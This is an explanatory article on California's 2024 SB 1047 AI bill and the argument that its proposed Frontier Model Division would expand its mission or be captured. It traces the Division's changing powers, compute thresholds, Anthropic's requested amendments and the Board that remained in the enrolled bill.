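# The mission-creep objection to SB 1047's Frontier Model Division

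## SB 1047 and the Division it proposed

California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal to regulate developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models, would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division to oversee those developers. Critics objected that the office would expand its work beyond the catastrophic risks that justified creating it, or would come to serve the companies it oversaw or some other interest.

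Mission creep is the gradual widening of an agency's work beyond the purpose for which legislators created it. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve a particular interest, often the industry it regulates, instead of the public. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that the Division was vulnerable to both. An agency with mission creep regulates too much, while a captured one may regulate too little or be strict only with weaker firms. Judging either charge requires knowing what the Division could do, which is difficult because the legislature rewrote its duties several times between February and July 2024, then removed the office in August, before it had employed anyone.

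### The bill

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, formally backed the bill and campaigned for it as co-sponsors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the Act (2024), the bill was meant to set guardrails for the most powerful models and "avoid the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms." The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it.

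The duties fell on anyone who developed a "covered model." The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer), or one likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Wiener later replaced the performance test with a cost requirement. Under the Legislature's June 5, 2024 text, training had to take more than 10^26 operations and use more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices.

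Two weeks later an Assembly committee added a rule for fine-tuning (further training of a model on new data). Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have produced a new covered model and taken over responsibility for it from the original developer. Nobody was close to either threshold at the time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the Act (2024) put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

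The bill aimed its rules at "critical harm," which by June meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- losses on the same scale from a model that autonomously does what would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

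The last item is a catch-all, so it is the natural place to look for room to expand, but its comparison with mass casualties sets a high threshold.

Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol for managing catastrophic risk throughout the model's life. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, name the tests that would support that assurance, and describe when the developer would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, a senior officer had to sign an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. The developer had to send the protocol and certificates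 to the Division and report any safety incident to it within 72 hours, including the theft of a model's weights.

The state Attorney General was responsible for enforcement and could sue for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could also order a model's shutdown or deletion, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The February text required the Attorney General to sue on reasonable cause; the California Legislature's April 16, 2024 text of SB 1047 made suing optional. The Division would advise the Attorney General on potential violations. It could also ask operators of large computing clusters for their records on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. No version of the bill let the Division bring a case or impose a fine.

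### The Division as first proposed

Wiener's original bill placed the Division inside the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer projects, and gave it twelve duties. Most of the central duties were paperwork: the Division would review developers' certifications and publish summaries, publish anonymized incident reports, issue guidance and standards, and accredit outside parties to certify that developers followed them. It would also draft model jury instructions for lawsuits over harm from covered models and appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when an AI event might justify a state of emergency.

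To pay for this, the Division could charge fees, including one for each certification, up to the reasonable cost of administering its part of the law. The fees would go into a dedicated fund, which the Division could spend only when the Legislature appropriated the money. Companies would have funded their own regulator, which is a familiar route to capture, but the Division would have needed a vote of the Legislature to pay for its own growth by raising fees.

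Several of the Division's proposed duties went beyond catastrophic risk. It was to advise the Legislature, on request, about AI legislation in general, and to monitor "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models." Its advisory committee on open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify) was to write evaluation guidelines for models without hazardous capabilities, and to consider tax credits for developers whose models the bill did not cover. None of these duties would have let the Division compel anyone to act, but the draft already contained part of the wide remit that critics feared, in the form of advice and monitoring.

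The Division could not approve or license models. The Assembly committee stated in its analysis that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI." A developer could submit its certification of compliance up to 30 days after putting a model on the market, so the Division could not block a release by withholding approval.

In the early drafts, however, the Division could add to what compliance required, including through guidance, though it had no veto over a model. The California Legislature's February text required a developer to implement all "covered guidance," which included applicable guidance from the Division. The developer's safety protocol had to meet any further criteria the Division set out in guidance, and its annual certification had to include any other information the Division judged useful.

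### How the duties changed before July

The Division's proposed role shrank in the spring. The California Legislature's April 16 text still included the market monitoring, the advice to the Legislature, and confidential forums where developers could share safety practices. By June 5 the bill no longer included any of the three. Accreditation of outside certifiers had become an optional scheme, and the Division was to issue only guidance, due by July 2026, on which models the law covered.

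The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reversed this direction on June 18 with amendments that gave the Division two stronger powers.

One of the Division's powers would be to issue yearly regulations, from January 1, 2027, setting how much computing power made a newly trained model a covered model and how much fine-tuning turned an existing covered model into a new one. The committee's reason was that nobody knew the right numbers. A model at 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous, and models at 10^26 might prove harmless, in which case the Division would waste its time on them. The fine-tuning figure looked even worse. According to leaked specifications, which the committee treated as roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while OpenAI's own documentation suggested that fine-tuning on about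 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behavior. Yet the bill held the original developer responsible until someone else had added nearly a third of the threshold amount of computing.

The committee described the Division's discretion over thresholds as "considerably constrained." Any update had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and target the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. If the Division issued no regulation, the original numbers would stand. For newly trained models the description seems fair, because the $100 million floor also applied and only the Legislature could change it. The Division had more discretion over fine-tuned models because that clause had no dollar floor. It could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold to reach firms that spent far less than $100 million, if they were building on a covered model. The committee's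 own example about tokens pointed toward a lower threshold.

The Division's other new power was to accredit auditors. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This was the provision closest to a licensing requirement, though the Division would not have judged any model itself.

The same amendments also removed some of the Division's powers. Developers now had only to "consider" its guidance, alongside guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards agency) and other reputable bodies. The committee also deleted the clauses that let the Division add criteria to safety protocols and demand extra information in certifications. But it abolished an exemption that had let developers escape most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training,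 that a model would have no hazardous capability, so every developer of a covered model would now answer to the Division.

Finally, the committee moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency, under the direct supervision of a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one member each.

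The committee expressly justified the Board by the Division's new powers. Because the Division would now decide who was subject to the law and, in the committee's view, how strictly to enforce compliance, the committee wanted transparency, accountability and public participation. It hoped that including several perspectives in the leadership would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias." The legislators who enlarged the office thus saw a version of the critics' problem and responded by adding supervision. It is debatable whether a board with a seat reserved for industry would prevent capture or encourage it, but that was only one of five seats, and elected officials or their appointing committees would have filled them all.

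After a July 2 hearing in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, the California Legislature's July 3, 2024 text of the Act dropped the Division's authority to accredit auditors and the certificate that a developer needed before release. The certificate was the closest the bill came to a licensing requirement, and it had been in the bill for about two weeks. Developers would still have to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and include the latest audit report in their annual certification, but the Division's role in audits was reduced to publishing guidance on how to conduct them.

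The other July changes were smaller. The state Labor Commissioner joined the Attorney General as an enforcer, but only of the whistleblower rules. The bill now explicitly allowed the Division's employees to report its violations to the State Auditor. The Division's proposed jury instructions now had to address how courts should take its regulations into account, so those regulations might affect court cases. The power to set thresholds stayed as the committee had written it in June, and it was the strongest power the Division still had when the Legislature took up the bill again in August.

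### From introduction to veto

Support for SB 1047 stayed broad but thinned as the bill drew attention. One senator voted against it in May and nine did in August, even though the Division had been removed by then, according to the Legislature's action log as reproduced on FastDemocracy's page on the Act (2024). The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the removal to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead." Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

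| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | – |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee; adds the Board | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
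| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee; amendments remove the Division | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill | – |

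## The argument that the Division would expand or be captured

### Ball's hypothetical

Dean Ball set out the mission-creep argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in June 2024, soon after the Assembly committee gave the Division power over the fine-tuning threshold. He was criticizing model-based regulation in general, which regulates AI models themselves rather than what people do with them. He used SB 1047 as his example because it was closer to becoming law than any other American bill of that kind. The essay is a thought experiment about an imaginary employee of the Division and gives no history of a real agency that behaved this way.

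Ball asks readers to assume that over ten or twenty years AI will probably threaten the economic interests of established groups with political influence, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. Ball also assumes that regulators feel pressure from those groups, or from politicians who answer to them. Both assumptions are modest, and the argument depends mostly on the inferences Ball draws from them.

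Ball imagines a Division employee who starts with the narrow job of policing models that might cause a catastrophe. He thinks the employee would have little to do however the technology turned out. If people were using AI to make bioweapons or launch cyberattacks that cause $500 million in damage, the FBI would step in and the state Attorney General would handle the lawsuits. If they were not, the employee would be filing safety certificates, since the Division could not approve or reject a model. The staff of a new office in that position want to prove its value, so they go looking for something to police.

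Ball is more persuasive about a quiet future, in which a specialised staff has a permanent mandate and few cases, than about a dangerous one. The bill's paperwork was supposed to make developers look for dangers before release, and that search would matter more if the dangers were real.

Ball then imagines an issue that the staff could take up. Parents begin to homeschool their children with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public school enrolment falls, putting jobs at risk, and the teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful political actors in California, treat this as an emergency. The Division has no authority over education, but it probably already oversees the model that the AI tutor runs on, because Ball expects large general-purpose models to beat specialised ones, a pattern known in AI research as the Bitter Lesson. Legislators and unions want to know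 whether the tutor is biased, whether it meets state curricular standards, and what happens when a child asks it how to make a bomb. The Division has the relevant experts, and it depends on these legislators and unions for its budget.

In Ball's scenario, the employee then rereads the developer's safety certificate less charitably. A stern letter follows, then perhaps a subpoena or a civil suit, nominally about catastrophic risk. In the next session, pleased legislators reward the Division with more staff and authority. Ball argues that regulation "does not spin out of control on day one" but grows through a series of such favours.

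This argument applies to model regulators in particular because one model has many uses. A regulator of the underlying model has some influence over everything that runs on it, which gives every profession threatened by AI a reason to lobby the same office. If teachers' unions captured an agency that regulated only classroom software, they would gain no influence over AI in law or medicine.

This argument is best treated as Ball's, although the economist Tyler Cowen sometimes gets credit for it. Cowen helped circulate Ball's criticism. He linked to an earlier critique of the bill, as Ball's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* records, and in April 2024 he published *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. That post is in Ball's words and concerns the difficulty of guaranteeing that nobody will misuse a general-purpose tool. Cowen does not say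 in either place that the Division would look for more to regulate.

### Three different charges

Ball's essay is about outsiders who push a regulator to do more. Capture by the AI companies came up only in the comments on Hyperdimensional, where a reader pointed out that the technology industry also has lobbyists and campaign money, and could use them to keep the Division from doing anything. Ball replied that this would be textbook regulatory capture. He thought it "quite likely" because the companies' fees would fund the Division's staff, and said he had left it out of the essay only because other writers had covered it well.

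The fees would have given companies limited leverage over the Division. The Division would have set them, and developers of covered models would have had to pay. Companies could not have withheld payment or paid extra in response to its decisions. Recruitment seems a likelier route to capture, because the Division would have needed staff who understood how frontier models are trained, and only a handful of companies employ people who have done that work.

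A separate complaint was that the bill itself favoured large incumbents, whatever the Division did. The trade group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill put heavier duties on new frontier models than on "derivative models," which it said large companies preferred. That argument is hard to reconcile with the June amendments, which left the original developer responsible for versions of its model that others had lightly fine-tuned. The lighter treatment of derivatives therefore helped people building on a large model at the expense of the company that made it.

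A better version of the complaint concerns fixed costs. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even worthwhile safety rules can reduce competition. Established drug companies cope with the Food and Drug Administration's requirements more easily than small innovators do, and many smaller banks closed after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. Under SB 1047, a newcomer spending $110 million on computing power would have faced much the same paperwork as the richest company in the industry. A newcomer spending less than $100 million would have faced none, unless it was fine-tuning someone else's covered model. This objection is to the statute itself, so abolishing the Division would not have answered it.

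Pressure to expand the Division and industry pressure to capture it could both have favored a lower fine-tuning threshold, even though expansion means too much regulation and capture usually means too little. A lower threshold would have brought more firms under the Division, which would suit an office that wants to grow and a union that wants AI tutors under scrutiny. Large developers might have welcomed it because it would have shifted responsibility for more fine-tuned models from them to their customers. They would also have had a reason to hesitate, because those customers buy their models.

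Holding both theories at once is a problem because, if a strict Division proves mission creep and a lenient one proves capture, nothing the Division did could have counted as evidence against its critics.

### What the theory of regulation supports

The idea that industries control their regulators owes most to the economist George Stigler. His 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He proposed that an industry with enough influence will use the state to keep out rivals. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A fifty-year retrospective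 in ProMarket names the "as a rule" sentence as the main case of his claiming too much.

Another of Stigler's examples is closer to Ball's story. By the early 1930s, trucks were taking freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that competed with trains by serving two or more railroad stations, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served just one. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail haul was long enough that trucks posed little threat. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

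The railroads in Stigler's example correspond to the teachers' unions in Ball's, and they seem to have turned rules about a new technology against a competitor. This supports Ball's assumptions more than his conclusion, because Stigler was explaining what the rules contained, not how a safety office gradually takes on a different job. Farmers wanted heavy trucks and often got them, and parents who liked AI tutors might similarly have pushed back against the unions.

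The idea that offices seek to grow is usually traced to the economist William Niskanen, whose *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) developed a formal theory in which the head of a government bureau tries to maximise its budget. The economist David Friedman, who disputes the theory, describes its mechanism in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*: the bureau knows what its work really costs and the legislature does not, so the bureau exaggerates the cost of doing less. SB 1047 left room for this because it capped fees at the Division's "reasonable costs," which the Division would have known better than anyone.

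Ball's mechanism differs from Niskanen's in that legislators are active from the start. They give the Division staff and powers in return for a favour, so nobody has to deceive them about costs. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), Niskanen began by assuming that whoever funds a bureau is passive, and only later allowed the funders to pursue interests of their own.

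None of this theory shows that a particular agency will go wrong. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily, and that plausibility falls well short of proof. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the Commission to take the railroads' view as it grew older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer predicted. To establish capture, a historian would have to show that the Commission did take the railroads' side, and then rule out other explanations. A rule that suits large firms may survive because the public likes it, or because American laws are hard to change.

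Ball's essay, like Olney's letter, is an informed prediction. The office it discusses never opened, so nobody can supply the evidence that Carpenter and Moss would want. They also object to treating capture as a reason to abandon an agency instead of protecting it. In the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional," so an agency could yield to the industry on some questions and to the industry's opponents on others. In practice, the risk of either depends on how much room the bill left for it.

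### Testing the argument against the June text

The bill's strongest protection against expansion appears to be its control on funding. The Division would have needed an appropriation before spending any fees, which would have limited its ability to grow on its own initiative. This would have done little in Ball's scenario, where legislators want the office to do more and use their control of the budget to pressure it.

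Ball's scenario fits the bill's text less well on the Division's powers. The unions' questions about bias and curricula had nothing to do with critical harm. The Division's guidance was not binding, and only the Attorney General could have brought the lawsuit Ball imagines. That suit would have had to allege that the developer neglected its duties concerning mass casualties or comparable disasters. The employee in Ball's scenario also doubts that the developer can rule out danger with "a reasonable margin of safety," a test the committee had just struck from the bill.

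The remaining wording was loose enough to serve as a pretext. A developer had to give "reasonable assurance" against "unreasonable risk," and experts disagreed about what good safety practice was. Under the Legislature's July 3 text, a court could impose a civil penalty for a violation that had harmed nobody. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million, enough to make a company listen to an informal request. The Attorney General would have held this threat with or without a Division. The Division would have added a full-time staff to look for violations.

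Ball concedes that the Division would have no authority over schools at first, and that legislators would have to expand its authority later. Legislators could also pass a law on AI tutors if the Division didn't exist. So the argument depends on how much easier such a law is to pass when an office already exists to administer it. An existing office seems likely to make some difference, but Ball gives no way to estimate how much.

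The Division could, however, have changed the thresholds without a new law. Ball noticed that the clause on fine-tuned models lacked the fixed $100 million floor that applied to new ones. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the bill's figures imply, the initial fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations worked out at about $30 million, which would have excluded almost any school-software company. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would have covered projects costing $1 million, and lowering it to 10^23 would have covered those costing $100,000.

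Cheaper computing would have widened the clause even if the Division had done nothing. If the price of an operation had halved, the same 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $15 million. The effect on new models would have been the opposite, because 10^26 operations would have cost $50 million and the fixed floor would have excluded them.

The committee's reasons for revisiting the fine-tuning threshold implied no obvious lower limit. In its example, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens could begin to change the behavior of a model trained on 13 trillion. If the original training used 10^26 operations, and each token takes as much computing in fine-tuning as in the original training, that fine-tuning would take about 1.5 × 10^18 operations and cost roughly $1.50. A change in behavior is very far from a capacity for mass casualties, and nobody proposed a threshold anywhere near that low. Still, an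 official who wanted a low threshold could have started from the committee's example.

Ball wrote that the Division had "complete power" over this threshold and could change it "at will." The committee called the Division's discretion "considerably constrained." Both overstated their case. The Division had to follow the criteria on scientific evidence and catastrophic risk. It also had to consider similar federal thresholds, comments from academics, industry and the open-source community, and the computing power used to train any covered models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. In the uneventful future Ball described, there would be no such models, which would weaken the case for lowering the threshold.

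He also asked whether the Division could set different thresholds for different industries, and saw no reason why it couldn't. But the bill's text called for a single fine-tuning threshold, and a lower one for education or legal services would have been hard to defend as aimed at the greatest risk of catastrophe. A clause in the July 3 text required the act to be read liberally, but only to carry out its purposes, which concerned threats to public safety.

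The Division could more feasibly have set a low threshold for everyone. It could have argued that cheap fine-tuning can strip out a model's safeguards, and the resulting rule would have covered tutoring companies too. Each company would have had to write a plan for preventing mass casualties, certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 hire an auditor. Those costs might have been prohibitive for a $1 million project, even if every official had acted in good faith. The criteria restricted the reasons the Division could give, but they left the threshold largely open, and the Division had to revisit it every year. On this point Ball had found a real gap in the bill, though a narrow one that a dollar floor could close. Legislators recognised this and added a $10 million floor in August.

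### Readers' objections and Ball's answers

Several readers accepted much of Ball's story but rejected his conclusion. One agreed that the Division would bend under pressure after a scandal, but thought having no agency would be worse, because politicians would then write a new law during a moral panic. The reader expected that law to be broader than SB 1047 and subject to the same bad incentives. Ball called the concern reasonable and said industry and policy analysts should get ahead of such risks by cheaper means than a permanent agency. The reader was not hopeful, since new media have usually set off panics, and thought the First Amendment had done more than good policy to contain them in the past. Neither could show that a small regulator prevents a large one. A small regulator might satisfy the demand for action, or legislators might give it the new powers.

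Another reader asked why the unions' questions were illegitimate. Parents might well want to know whether an AI tutor is biased or will show a child adult content, and developers have financial reasons to cut corners. This is a good objection to the example, because a regulator can also widen its remit to address a serious problem, and the hypothetical works as a warning only if the unions' real aim is to protect jobs. Ball could reply that an office for catastrophic risk is the wrong place to settle questions about schooling, even fair ones.

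A reader asked Ball how to avoid this dynamic, perhaps by listing the exact situations in which a regulator could act. Ball replied that narrow interventions belonged with the Attorney General or other law enforcement. He objected to "creating people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day." Another reader compared the Division to an army, which a country maintains before anyone invades. Ball answered that national security agencies and the police already guard against catastrophes from other technologies, and that governments would quickly create new powers if AI proved as dangerous as the bill supposed. He said that, as of June 2024, models kept growing and the predicted dangers had not appeared. His answer assumes that a warning would come early enough for governments to act, which supporters of the bill doubted.

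The reader who expected AI companies to lobby against the Division also thought they could threaten to leave California. Ball replied that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to anyone who distributed a model in the state. Another reader noted that a company could still refuse to serve Californians, which would be an expensive but powerful threat. Industry lobbying might therefore have checked the expansion Ball feared. This did not reassure him, because he considered capture by the companies an equally serious danger to innovation and competition.

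The bluntest reply came from a supporter of SB 1047 who had expected regulatory capture all along. This reader agreed that if catastrophic risks never materialised, such bills would make the world worse by slowing useful technology, but thought the protection was worth it. Ball said he could do little to convince someone who already accepted those drawbacks, but that many people, including, he thought, Senator Wiener, believed the bill would have few or none. The supporter's argument makes sense for mission creep, since an overactive Division might delay AI tutors and still catch a dangerous model. It makes much less sense for capture by the AI companies, because a Division that served the developers might not provide that protection.

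## The August 2024 amendments

### Anthropic's request

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, was one of the companies the Division would have overseen. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes, including abolishing the Division (Anthropic, 2024).

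Anthropic agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that frontier developers should publish safety plans. It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer before any harm had occurred if its plan fell short of "reasonable assurance," and Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which plans worked. Its own plan was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product. Anthropic wanted the state to require a published plan, leave the contents to the developer, and hold the developer liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

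The complaint about the Division followed from this, because a state that enforces standards needs officials to define them. Anthropic thought that the Division and the other enforcers would have a "broad yet vague" mandate in a field without established practices, and no experience of building frontier models. It considered it reasonable to worry that the Division, "depending on its opinions or political agenda," might harm startups and independent developers as well as frontier companies.

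Anthropic's objection overlaps with Ball's, but Ball described an office whose narrow job widens over years under outside pressure. Anthropic thought the job was too wide from the start, and it feared political influence as well as honest mistakes about safety. It also argued for abolishing the Division only if the state stopped prescribing standards, since the Division would then no longer be needed.

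Anthropic proposed that the existing Government Operations Agency take over setting the threshold for covered models. The agency could raise the threshold after public consultation but could not lower it. A fine-tuned model would count as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

The company had an obvious interest in lighter enforcement. A company that lobbies to remove its future regulator is also exerting industry influence, though on the Legislature rather than an agency.

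### What the Legislature changed

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on August 15 with amendments from Senator Wiener that removed the Division. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates the amended text to August 19 and further amendments to August 22.

The table below compares the Division's powers on July 3 with the enrolled bill, the version both houses passed. By July 3, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the Assembly Judiciary Committee had amended those powers. In the right-hand column, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), "the agency" means the Government Operations Agency.

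| Power | July 3 text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for new models | Division updates it yearly; fixed $100 million floor | Agency updates it yearly with the Board's approval; same floor |
| Fine-tuning threshold | Division updates it yearly; no dollar floor | Agency updates it yearly with the Board's approval; fixed $10 million floor |
| Safety guidance | Division issues it; developers must consider it | Agency issues it with the Board's approval; developers must consider it |
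| Auditor rules | Division issues non-binding guidance; audits start in 2028 | Agency issues binding regulations with the Board's approval; audits start in 2026 |
| Certifications | Developers certify compliance to the Division under penalty of perjury | Developers send a statement of compliance to the Attorney General; no mention of perjury |
| Incident reports | To the Division within 72 hours; Division publishes them anonymized | To the Attorney General within 72 hours; no duty to publish |
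| Fees | Division charges developers up to its reasonable costs | None |

The amendments dropped several of the Division's duties altogether, so no official would have to appoint committees on AI emergencies or open-source models, or draft jury instructions. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, which under the July text would have gone only to the Division. They could make redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, but the Attorney General could ask for the full versions.

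### Whether the agency could lower the thresholds

The Legislature did not adopt Anthropic's proposal that the agency could only raise the threshold. The enrolled bill told the agency to "update" both compute thresholds every year, without specifying a direction. It also slightly loosened the criteria for the thresholds, which in July had to target models that posed the "greatest risk" of critical harm but by the end of August only had to target those that posed a "significant risk".

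The dollar floors, which only a new law could change, protected against a lower compute threshold. A model had to exceed both the agency's compute threshold and the relevant cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that lowering the compute thresholds would therefore achieve nothing. He expected that by 2027, 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and 3 × 10^25 would cost less than $10 million, so any project expensive enough for the law to cover would already be above the compute threshold.

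For new models this seems right, because any fall in the price of computing would have left the $100 million floor as the only limit that mattered. For fine-tuned models it depends on how far the price fell. If the initial threshold had still cost about $30 million to reach, the agency could have lowered it to 10^25 operations and brought in projects costing between $10 million and $30 million. If the price had fallen by two-thirds, the $10 million floor would have kept that change from bringing in any more projects.

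Even without any fall in price, the floor ruled out the case Ball had worried about, because a school-software company that spent $1 million on fine-tuning would not have become the developer of a covered model, whatever the agency did. For the most expensive models, the floor was lower than the one Anthropic wanted. If a model had cost $1 billion, Anthropic's rule would have exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on fine-tuning it, while the final bill exempted only those who spent $10 million or less.

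### The Board did not replace the Division

The final bill contains the Board of Frontier Models and no Division, but that alone does not show that the Board replaced the Division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of a successor bill, *SB 53*, describes the Board as a "new state agency" that SB 1047 would have created to oversee the development of powerful models. Mowshowitz said the Board would have the power to adjust thresholds and write the rules for audits.

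The Board had been in the bill since June as the Division's supervisor, and it kept a supervisory role. The agency would write the regulations and guidance, which could take effect only after the Board approved them. The August amendments enlarged the Board from five members to nine. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, the Governor would choose five of them, subject to Senate confirmation. These five would be one member from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and three specialists, one each in AI safety, protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

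The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two, and the bill did not specify a background for them.

Industry's reserved share of the Board thus fell from one seat in five to one in nine. The bill also barred members from having a financial interest in any entity that the Board regulated, either when they joined or during their terms. Qualifications for members appear in the California Legislature's floor analysis of the August 22 text but not in its analysis of the August 19 text, so legislators probably added these rules that week. The rules would have excluded serving executives of large AI developers, so the industry seat would have had to go to someone from a company outside the law's scope or to a former executive who had sold their shares. But the bill did not make members wait after leaving the Board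 before taking a job with a covered developer.

The rules offered less protection against political pressure. Members were barred from taking instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could remove them at will, so a Governor could dismiss one of their own appointees over a vote. Legislative leaders, a source of pressure in Ball's scenario, would have controlled four of the nine seats.

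The need for two approvals made expansion harder. An agency that wanted stricter audit rules would have had to persuade the Board, and a Board that wanted to expand regulation could not have written the rules itself. But a Board that favored the industry could have blocked rules indefinitely. If it had rejected every proposed change to the thresholds, the original numbers would have stayed in force. Developers might sometimes have preferred higher thresholds, which would have required the agency's agreement as well.

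### How far the amendments met the objection

Ball's scenario depended on a specialised staff with too little to do, and the amendments removed the office that would have employed them. The Government Operations Agency already had other work, so it did not need to find AI problems to justify its existence. Some specialists would probably have remained, because the bill let the Governor appoint an executive officer to run the Board, and somebody had to revise the thresholds, audit rules and guidance every year. The July text had required the Division to review its guidance only every two years.

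The amendments ended the fees that had led Ball to expect the companies to capture the Division. The work would still be subject to politics, because the agency would now depend on the state's General Fund, which legislators control.

Another part of the bill had also raised concerns about private money. SB 1047 proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Early drafts let the Department of Technology, which was then also going to house the Division, accept donations for the cluster. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, warned in a comment reproduced in a spring legislative committee analysis that these donations would probably come from large AI companies and could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture." The final bill still allowed private donations, but only to the University of California, which would have had no part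 in regulating the donors.

The amendments did, however, expand the state's power over audits. In the July version, the Division could only recommend how auditors should work. The final bill let the agency set binding rules, with civil penalties for auditors who broke them intentionally or recklessly. It also moved the start of audits up two years, to January 2026, a year before the agency's first regulations were due. Someone who feared that officials would keep adding requirements had reason to dislike the new power, but its scope was limited. Auditors would check only compliance with the bill's own safety duties, and the regulations had to be consistent with federal guidance. The agency could have made audits slower and more expensive, but not extended them to questions such as whether an AI tutor was biased.

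Mowshowitz considered the objection "moot" after these changes. He allowed that regulation might still grow over time, but thought the political incentives "should be far less concerning now." He still regretted losing the Division, because it would have given the state government people who understood frontier models, and he thought government badly needed that competence. Some other supporters also regretted its removal. Ari Kagan, cofounder of the AI toolmaker Momentum, told CalMatters (2024) that it weakened the bill, though he still wanted the bill to pass.

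### Whether the Attorney General could stretch the law

Removing the Division left the Attorney General with more information and the same responsibility for lawsuits. Ball's argument about political incentives could therefore apply to that office too. The Attorney General is an elected politician, and teachers' unions could ask for a lawsuit against an AI company as easily as they could ask for a stern letter from the Division. Y Combinator, a startup investor, had raised a related worry in opposition comments that the California Legislature reproduced for the July 2 hearing, warning that the bill's vague language "could be expanded or reinterpreted later."

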